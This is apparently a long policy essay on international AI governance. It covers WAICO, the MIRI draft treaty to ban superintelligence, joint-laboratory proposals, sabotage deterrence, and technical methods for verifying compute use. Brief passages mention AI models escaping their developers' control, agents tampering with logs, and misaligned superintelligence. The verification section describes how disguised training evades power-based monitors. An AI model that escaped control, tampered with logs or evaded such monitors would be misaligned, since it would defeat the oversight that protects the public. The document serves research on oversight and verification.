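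China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

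Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping presenting WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the event and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. Xinhua is China's state news agency and would be expected to cover the event favorably. Its two reports don't mention inspection powers, voting rules or a budget.

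In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes basing WAICO on a framework convention, with protocols that would add duties as governments agreed to them. Every member would have equal standing in the main assembly, and an advisory council would give developers, governments and affected communities an equal voice. Richer members would finance a technology fund, and separate bodies would share computing power and evaluate frontier models, each with its own voting rules. Huang's design is separate from the agreement that the 29 countries signed.

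| Proposal | Members | Powers | Trigger | Voting and funding | Correcting its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's IAEA for superintelligence | Not specified | Inspect, audit, restrict deployment | A level of capability or compute | Not specified | Not specified |
| Gutierrez's initiative | States | Issue red notices | High-risk harm from AI | Supermajority; funding not specified | Arbitration of disputed notices |
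| Certification of countries | States that meet the standards | Audit regulators; members restrict trade | A failed audit | Board of leading and other AI states, experts and civil society; funding not specified | Regular revision, with no deadline |
| The Call's institution | Open to UN members | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | A capability threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
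| Singapore's convention | All states | Left to the treaty and later protocols | Not specified | Not specified | Later protocols |
| Huang's design for WAICO | States | Set binding standards, monitor compliance | Risk level of the AI system | Equal standing in the assembly; richer members pay into a fund | Later protocols |

Almost none of the proposals include a funding plan, which is a serious gap. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that the UK committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute in 2023, which was generous by government standards. It also cites an estimate that the largest cloud computing companies would make $527 billion of capital investments in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the institute's two-year budget in a little over two hours. Chowdhury, whose proposal Maas and Villalobos also review, would make all companies that develop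 or use generative AI pay for a global regulator, with no conditions attached to the money. That would raise enough, but the payments would need to follow a fixed formula so that companies couldn't use them to bargain each year.

### Whether the United States and China would join

Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little reason to accept outside limits. China cannot accept checks that give foreigners access to confidential model weights and training methods. The think tank believes durable cooperation may come only after a crisis.

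This claim is probably right about the current American government, which rejected global governance of AI in September 2026, but it is less convincing as a claim about incentives. Regulating American companies does not protect Americans from a Chinese model that escapes its developer's control. Only an agreement with China could do much to reduce that risk.

The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, answered in a March 2026 declaration that governments use geopolitical competition as an excuse and that the public expects them to put safety first. This is a fair moral argument, but it gives neither government a new reason to join.

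ICAO's history suggests that an international body can be useful before every great power joins. The Soviet Union did not attend the 1944 conference that created ICAO and joined only in 1970, when ICAO's standards were well established and Soviet airlines wanted to fly abroad. But ICAO's founders included the United States, which built most of the world's airliners, while the 20 countries behind the Call have very few developers of frontier models.

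Technical work may be the easiest way to involve both the United States and China. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily cooperate on technical AI standards, but that their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The two countries might agree on a way to test whether agents tamper with their logs, even if they would not agree on an ethical principle.

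### Inspections and secrets

An inspector who can judge whether a model is safe may also learn how to build one. Trager and colleagues think an international body that inspected the leading companies directly would probably spread those companies' methods. In their scheme, national officials inspect the companies and see their secrets, while international auditors see only how well those officials do their job. Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese companies, which removes part of China's objection to international inspection.

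The people who write the standards would still learn some secrets. Suppose a company finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power. A limit based on computing power would then be ten times too high, but the company would not want to tell a foreign official why. Trager and colleagues point out that the official may not need to know the method. If regulators report how much computing power each model used and how well it scored on tests, anyone can calculate that efficiency has improved.

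For more sensitive information, they suggest copying how the IAEA handles intelligence from governments. The agency shows it to only a few staff, who sign confidentiality agreements, and punishes leaks. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining why it is needed, though other governments would then have less reason to adopt it.

The firewall makes correction harder because it can hide embarrassing failures as well as secrets. A national regulator that wants its companies to win might tell the auditors that it has found no problems, and the auditors would have no logs of their own to check that claim against. They could reduce this risk by demanding the raw logs from a few randomly chosen incidents each year, with the technical secrets removed. How far equipment could verify compliance without exposing secrets depends partly on engineering.

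### Whether a treaty would come too late

Supporters of a framework convention usually cite the ozone treaty, which took 30 months to get from the framework to the first protocol. If AI capability doubled every six months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The climate convention is a worse precedent, because its members never agreed on a voting rule for most decisions and have had to rely on consensus since the 1990s. The first text of an AI convention should set the rules for voting on protocols, before governments know which side of each vote they will be on.

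Governments can negotiate an international body quickly. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the Chicago Convention, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Ratification took more than two years, but a provisional organisation opened in June 1945 and did the work in the meantime. Trager and colleagues want governments to settle the structure of an AI body within six months of a summit and to write the standards separately. The Chicago negotiators had an advantage, since most came from allied or neutral countries that wanted to start air services after the war.

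If Chatham House is right that governments will act only after a crisis, the drafting still has to happen beforehand. The Hugging Face breach led to the Call within about ten weeks, but it was not a big enough shock to produce a treaty.

### Who gets a say

Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a durable agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. The reasons are practical as well as moral. AI agents can attack a hospital in any country, and a developer that wants to avoid the rules could operate from a country outside the system.

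However, poorer countries may not want the same things as the body's founders. Chatham House reports that many of them care more about getting access to AI, chips and data than about writing AI rules. WAICO and Huang's technology fund both appeal to that interest. The nuclear bargain similarly offered peaceful technology in return for inspections. Trager and colleagues propose a different kind of help. Their organisation would monitor companies for any government that lacked a capable regulator, so that a poor country would not lose its certificate just because it could not afford a regulator.

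The proposals would also give board seats to countries without frontier developers. The IAEA reserves ten board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, chosen by the outgoing board. An AI body could do the same for leading AI states, and the list would change as countries caught up. The FATF lacks such a balance. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, but it has about 40 members, so most of those jurisdictions have no vote on the rules.

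Even a perfectly balanced board would represent governments, many of them unelected. In *Noema* in September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global citizens' assembly. Members of such assemblies are usually ordinary people chosen by lottery, who spend several weekends hearing from experts and debating, then vote on recommendations. A lottery that picked 100 people in proportion to world population would select about 18 from India, 17 from China and four from the United States.

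Ireland used a citizens' assembly in 2016–2017 to consider its ban on abortion. The assembly recommended ending the ban, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. A global assembly could only advise, because there is no global electorate to vote on its recommendations. Participants from some countries might also be afraid to contradict their government. An assembly could help with questions that experts have no special right to answer, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research, though it would be no use for detecting a misaligned agent. It could also look at whether an AI body had drifted towards the interests of the companies or governments it regularly dealt with, since the assembly's members would serve only temporarily and have no careers to protect.

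### A club, a universal treaty or several bodies

A small club of countries could start soonest. Trager and colleagues expect countries that trust each other to share more information and to accept each other's judgement on what they cannot share. But a small club would have less legitimacy, because outsiders have little reason to obey rules they did not help to write. Which countries join matters more than how many. The United States and China alone would cover most frontier development. A club of American allies would be easier to form, but it would leave out China, the country whose behaviour worries its members most.

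A universal treaty could represent every country, but Chatham House warns that UN negotiations tend to settle on whatever the least willing government will accept.

In practice, several institutions with overlapping jobs and members are forming instead of either of these. Hatz finds researchers who expect such a "regime complex". By late 2026 there was already a UN panel, a network of testing institutes, WAICO, the Paris Declaration and a channel between Washington and Beijing. Kazakhstan had joined WAICO and signed the Call, so governments do not seem to regard the two as rival camps yet.

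Overlap between bodies is expensive, and Guterres has warned that a patchwork of incompatible rules "raises costs, divides the world – and protects no one", according to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*. If incident reports go to five different places, analysts may also miss a pattern that one person reading them all would have noticed. The obvious fix is for all the bodies to use the same reporting format and share the reports they receive, which requires far less trust than a common inspectorate.

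It is harder to decide whether the bodies should accept each other's test results. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, forbids countries in its certification systems from repeating each other's tests. This saves companies a lot of money and stops governments from using tests to keep out imports. But regulators around the world accepted the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX in much the same way. For ordinary models, the savings are probably worth the risk. For the few most capable ones, having a second team repeat the most important tests without seeing the first team's results would cost very little compared with training the model.

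## Proposals for a joint laboratory or a ban on superintelligence

Standards bodies and inspectorates would let private companies keep building more capable AI, and would correct the companies when something went wrong. Some researchers and campaigners think that correction would come too late for superintelligence. They want governments either to build the most advanced AI in a single joint project or to stop everyone from building it.

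### The argument for prevention

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, propose stopping AI development well short of superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce it. They argue that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks or mass surveillance and learn from them, but that a misaligned superintelligence might disempower people permanently, leaving them no chance to correct the mistake.

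The argument does not require certainty that AI would cause extinction. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely accidents. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 per cent, while 38 per cent put it at 10 per cent or higher. As with Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, nobody can safely test who is right. But even a 1 per cent chance would be an enormous risk, so much of the dispute is about whether the proposed remedies would reduce it, and what drawbacks they would have.

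### What a "CERN for AI" could be

CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of its particle accelerators. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to the American scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted a large, well-funded centre for basic research that would share its results with the world.

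Others have since used the phrase for quite different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a centre for training frontier models, one for applying AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and one for studying how to understand and control AI. The last would be the easiest to start because it would not require anyone else to stop developing AI. But this also means it would not end the race between developers, who could ignore its warnings.

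CERN is good at finding its own mistakes. In September 2011, physicists timing neutrinos sent from CERN to a laboratory in Italy reported that the particles had travelled faster than light. They published the result and invited others to look for an error. Within six months they had found a loose cable, and a second team had measured a normal speed. Two separate teams at CERN, each with its own large detector, also independently found the Higgs boson in 2012. Member governments can also correct CERN by cutting its budget or leaving. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

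An open AI laboratory could work much like CERN, whose openness makes it reliable. But publishing a method for building dangerous AI would help everyone who wanted to build it, so openness becomes harder to maintain as the research becomes more dangerous.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. Belfield projects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Almost no company could afford this, although a few of the largest cloud companies could, given how much they already invest.

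Belfield's project would begin with a pilot, grow according to the results, absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Starting with a pilot is sensible because governments could cancel it with little loss. The order of the later steps is a weakness, since China would see its rivals pool their resources years before anyone offered it a deal. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for a similar reason.

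### One legal developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes the most ambitious version, a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Member governments would ban everyone else from training models with more than about 10^24 operations and require cloud companies to block larger runs.

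MAGIC would first experiment with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would add capabilities only after it had succeeded, and would do so slowly. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

The best argument for a single project is that a sole legal developer could wait without fear of a competitor overtaking it. *Taking control* (2023) makes this point about combining MAGIC with a global limit on computing power. The consortium could do its safety research without getting drawn into a race.

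However, removing the project's competitors also removes people who might expose its mistakes. Other countries' regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did, and outsiders discovered several of OpenAI's failures in 2026. MAGIC's security rules would make this problem worse. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, face prison for disclosing secrets, and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. A scientist who found a flaw in a safety proof could not publish the finding or take it to a rival laboratory.

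Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. If each laboratory had its own scientific leadership and tried to break the others' models, the network could recover some of the benefits of competition. It would still need outside inspectors, because the laboratories would have the same funders and possibly the same assumptions.

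The proposal also cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a success that MAGIC could repeat. But the ozone treaty's members later had to restrict HFCs too, and they could correct that mistake partly because independent scientists were free to study the chemicals. Few people outside MAGIC could study its models.

Hausenloy and colleagues also don't explain who would decide whether a safety proof was good enough, or how members could overrule that decision. Governments hoping for new medicines and a share of the profits would have reason to accept a weak proof. A member that lost confidence could leave, but it would give up its share of the benefits and still face the danger if the others continued.

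### The draft treaty from MIRI

MAGIC would work only if governments could stop everyone else from doing the same work, and the MIRI draft sets out how they might do that. The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. It measures chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Level | Rule |
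|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a group of chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

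According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that could go unmonitored, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^24 would take nearly two years. Governments would have 120 days to find and register larger groups. They would also monitor chip factories, which is feasible because a few companies dominate production of the most advanced chips.

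The draft also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Without these restrictions, better methods would gradually make a limit on computing power ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what about 3,900 can do now. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

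Hidden research is probably the hardest kind to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. A new method of building AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

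One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. It concentrated on training because, in 2025, running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. By November 2026 METR had found that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. A treaty that did not restrict the use of such models might therefore let people use them to help with the research it banned. Scher and colleagues warned that a later agreement would need more invasive controls on how people use AI, and those controls now seem necessary.

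### How the ban could change or end

The treaty's technical staff would test models trained within the limits to see whether they were still low enough. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar method in their plan for a "pause button". If a new model matched an older one's scores with less computing power, their plan would lower the limit accordingly. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it.

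That council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto a decision. Other members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. This arrangement realistically reflects who has power over AI, and two governments can agree faster than 150. It would also give other countries that host monitored data centres no vote on the rules.

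Under the MIRI draft, inspecting an undeclared site at short notice would require the council's consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. An accused government has no such veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the technical body's data and letting them use their own intelligence services. Still, it would be better to let one council member demand an inspection of the other.

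A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. This is far stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left while keeping its nuclear facilities. A milder exit rule would let a country build up chips under the treaty and then leave to use them. But countries might be much slower to join an agreement that is so hard to leave.

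It is less clear how anyone would learn that the ban was no longer needed. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a record of solved alignment problems over many years, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Researchers might not be able to build such a record without studying more capable models, which the treaty would forbid. The technical body could permit exceptions for safety research, but either power could veto them.

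A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticises an earlier call for a pause because it had no exit criteria. The MIRI draft treaty includes exit conditions, but they set no measurable standard, and the treaty has no end date. A scheduled vote every few years on whether to relax specific restrictions would help. The ban should not expire automatically, though, since expiry dates suit permissions better than restrictions.

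### Campaigns for a ban

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. ControlAI, a campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded and leads, wants governments to write such a ban into law. Miotti co-wrote both the MAGIC proposal and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

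Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. This is true, but each government may believe its own version would be safe. Three months later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

The campaigners also doubt that companies will restrain themselves. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models were too dangerous. OpenAI had just said that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Other staff could have taken over the assessments, but a company can close its own safety team whenever it likes, which is a good reason to have an outside check.

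*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence by September 2026. More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A British law would cover Google DeepMind's work in London, but the company could move that work abroad unless other countries passed similar laws.

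Defining superintelligence is another problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the American bill would ban. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no court could easily test. In practice, the draft relies on numerical limits and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This rule is much easier to enforce but would also catch some harmless projects.

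### Lost benefits and whether it is too late

A long halt would also harm people, including those who died of diseases that more capable AI might have helped to cure. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy also warns that a pause would probably frighten investors, and that AI development might then take a very long time to restart.

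The disagreement depends partly on how much a halt would reduce the risk of extinction and how many deaths superintelligence could prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, and suppose superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths. A halt of more than about 13 years would then lead to more deaths than it prevented. A longer halt would be justified if superintelligence prevented far fewer deaths or if the halt reduced the risk by more. Counting future generations would further strengthen the case for waiting. People could also end a halt that turned out to be a mistake, but extinction is irreversible.

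Superpower rivalry and money, which Singapore's foreign minister cited at the UN, may already have ruled out a halt. *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (NUS News, 2026) reports that Jungpil Hahn, a professor in Singapore, also had doubts about a worldwide pause that Anthropic had proposed in June. Hahn thought the pause would be difficult to enforce and that Anthropic had a vested interest in it.

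These are strong reasons to expect no halt soon, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. They suggest building up to a halt in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, then advance notice of major training runs, and only later binding limits. The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came. However, more chips and better methods would make a later ban harder to check.

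They also expect critics to worry about authoritarianism, since the treaty would centralise computing facilities and monitor researchers. They reply that without a halt, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That would be worse than a powerful inspectorate, but the inspectorate could still abuse its powers, so courts and legislatures in each country would need the power to stop inspectors from spying on people for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

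### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain governments without a treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would hold back from trying to dominate the others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre.

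The main attraction of deterrence is that rivals would not have to trust each other or agree on anything. The threat to attack is fairly believable, because a country might fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival controlled it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people.

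Critics doubt that this would be stable. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an obvious attack. Here it would have to attack first, based on a guess about how close its rival was to superintelligence. Suppose each of two governments has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly deciding that the other is about to succeed. The chance of at least one such mistake over ten years is about 64 per cent. A government might also mistake its own misaligned agents for foreign saboteurs, since tracing an attack can take days, as it did at Hugging Face.

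The threat of sabotage also encourages countries to hide their projects, which makes such mistakes more likely. Iran's nuclear program is a discouraging precedent. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed many of its centrifuges, but Iran later enriched far more uranium. After the bombing of June 2025, international inspectors lost track of nuclear material they had previously measured. Attacks can delay a project, but they can also leave governments without the information they need to decide whether another attack is necessary.

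The MIRI draft does not rule out force either. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations if other methods fail. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also calls for strict enforcement in reply to the objection that some countries would refuse to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book, think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

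The draft adds steps that could prevent a mistaken attack. A government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Except in an emergency, the accuser would try sanctions and other measures before attacking. If it attacked, it would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The council would then review the attack, although the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

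Under mutual sabotage, no one is responsible for hearing such an explanation or reviewing an attack afterwards. A government could stop making threats, but it could not end the arrangement for other governments.

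## Technical tests: can compliance with an AI agreement be checked

Governments cannot enforce a treaty, or even judge when to threaten sabotage, without knowing what is happening in each other's data centres. An inspector would need to know who has the chips, what they are running, and how capable and safe the resulting model is. Inspectors could probably find the chips behind a very large project today, and in a few years they may be able to check what chips they have already located are doing. But nobody has a reliable way to establish that a capable model is aligned.

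### How much hardware a banned training run needs

Suppose an agreement bans training with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip might deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. A training run at that limit would take one chip about 2.9 million days, so a developer could finish it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips, or in a year with about 7,900.

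The lower an agreement sets its limit on training, the fewer chips a violation requires, and the harder it is for inspectors to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit training. The lowest limit is 10^24 operations, in the MIRI draft, and the highest is 10^27. A 100-day run would reach the lower limit with about 290 chips and the higher one with about 290,000.

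Better algorithms reduce the hardware a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year, and the table shows the effect of this rate on a model that initially needs 10^26 operations.

| Years after governments set the limit | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
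| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

After three years, a fixed limit of 10^26 operations would let developers train models that would have needed 27 times that much computing power when the limit was set. To keep catching the same models, governments would have to lower the limit to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and inspectors would be looking for 1,100 chips instead of 29,000.

More efficient chips cause a different problem. If chips became twice as fast without using more power, a given training run would need half as many chips and half the electricity, but the same number of operations. A limit on operations would still cover the run, but limits on the number of chips and inspections for large buildings would catch fewer runs.

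Limits on training cannot catch small changes to a finished model. Gomes points out that the most dangerous changes, those that remove a model's safeguards, need hardly any computing power.

### Finding the chips

Governments could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. Krawec has assessed 24 of the IAEA's verification tools for possible use on AI. A chip registry looks feasible because only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only one other firm makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

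Chips that companies already own are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Other records could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would still have no known owner, about 35 times as many as the 100-day run needs. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

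Satellite images can reveal large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a classifier found every data centre in its sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones. The 29,000-chip run would therefore be visible, but the equivalent run three years later, at about one megawatt, would probably not be. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips.

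A chip could also help prove its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method still needs engineering work but no basic research.

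A registry would need such checks because chips can be smuggled. Gomes reports that one network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about two months.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre and count its chips, but the chips look the same whatever they are running. Researchers have therefore tried to identify what the chips are running from the electricity they use. During large-scale training, chips alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern.

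In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in one H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways. The most effective disguise reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but adding a rule raised it to at least 98 per cent. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) got similar accuracy from the chip's own sensors, but detection of the hardest disguised case fell to 43 per cent. An operator may also be able to falsify a chip's own readings, so an external probe is safer.

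A detector that learns from examples of cheating may miss a method nobody has tried before. To avoid this, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, based a monitor on recordings of permitted work alone and had it flag everything else. In a day's test, the monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If those recordings are corrupted, however, the monitor can miss training while appearing to work normally, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording step closely. Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

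A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which five-minute readings detected at least 96 per cent of unconcealed training, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Against the best concealment the researchers found, a full day of readings caught at least 87 per cent of runs. In small experiments, an operator using that concealment also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power for the same result. This is encouraging, because a check that makes cheating much more expensive is useful even if it sometimes fails. Nobody has yet repeated the test on a real data centre.

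These methods mostly distinguish training from running a finished model, but inspectors would also need to check that nobody was using a finished model for banned research.

One way to check compliance is to record everything that enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes a hash of this traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes and later picks some at random, and the company has to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If a company misreports one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. For one false record in a million, the chance is only 0.3 per cent. The device has not been built, but Cankaya and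 colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps and random sampling.

Inspectors can then repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. Small rounding differences between chips have been an obstacle, because an inspector who accepts approximate matches leaves some room for cheating. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced models' outputs exactly, without needing identical chips. For training, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which a provider hashes its records in blocks and the customer recomputes some of them, though the system still allows small numerical differences.

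Larger trials have begun. The engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing is running another trial on working computers in Europe. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, an independent team plans the attacks without showing the company the plan, and the results will be published even if they are bad, which makes the trial a much better test than a developer's own demonstration.

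Hardware that reports on itself could eventually be more precise. Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement of what software they are running, a process called attestation. But Ansari considers attestation unready for checking frontier training, partly because such training uses thousands of chips together. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations is further away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years for it to be widely adopted, so it might not be in wide use before 2032. By then, at the rate of progress in the table above, a limit set today would be hundreds of times too high unless governments had kept lowering it.

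Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers them the easiest methods to start with, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Deployed |
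| Site visits | Which chips are at a declared site | Deployed in other fields |
| International chip registry | Who received new chips | On paper |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering |
| Power readings from one chip | Whether it is training a model | Tested under attack in a laboratory |
| Power readings from a data centre | Whether it is training a large model | Tested under attack in simulations |
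| Network taps | Whether records match the traffic | Pilot under way |
| Recomputation | Whether the declared work is genuine | Prototyped |
| Attestation | What software a chip ran | Deployed commercially, but not for treaties |
| Meters on chips | How many operations a chip performed | On paper |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Deployed |

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, so that one could catch what another missed. But they expect that a determined government could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Harack (2026) estimates in *AI Verification* that a robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. These methods are all for data centres. According to Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*,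 checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons is likely to face severe political obstacles.

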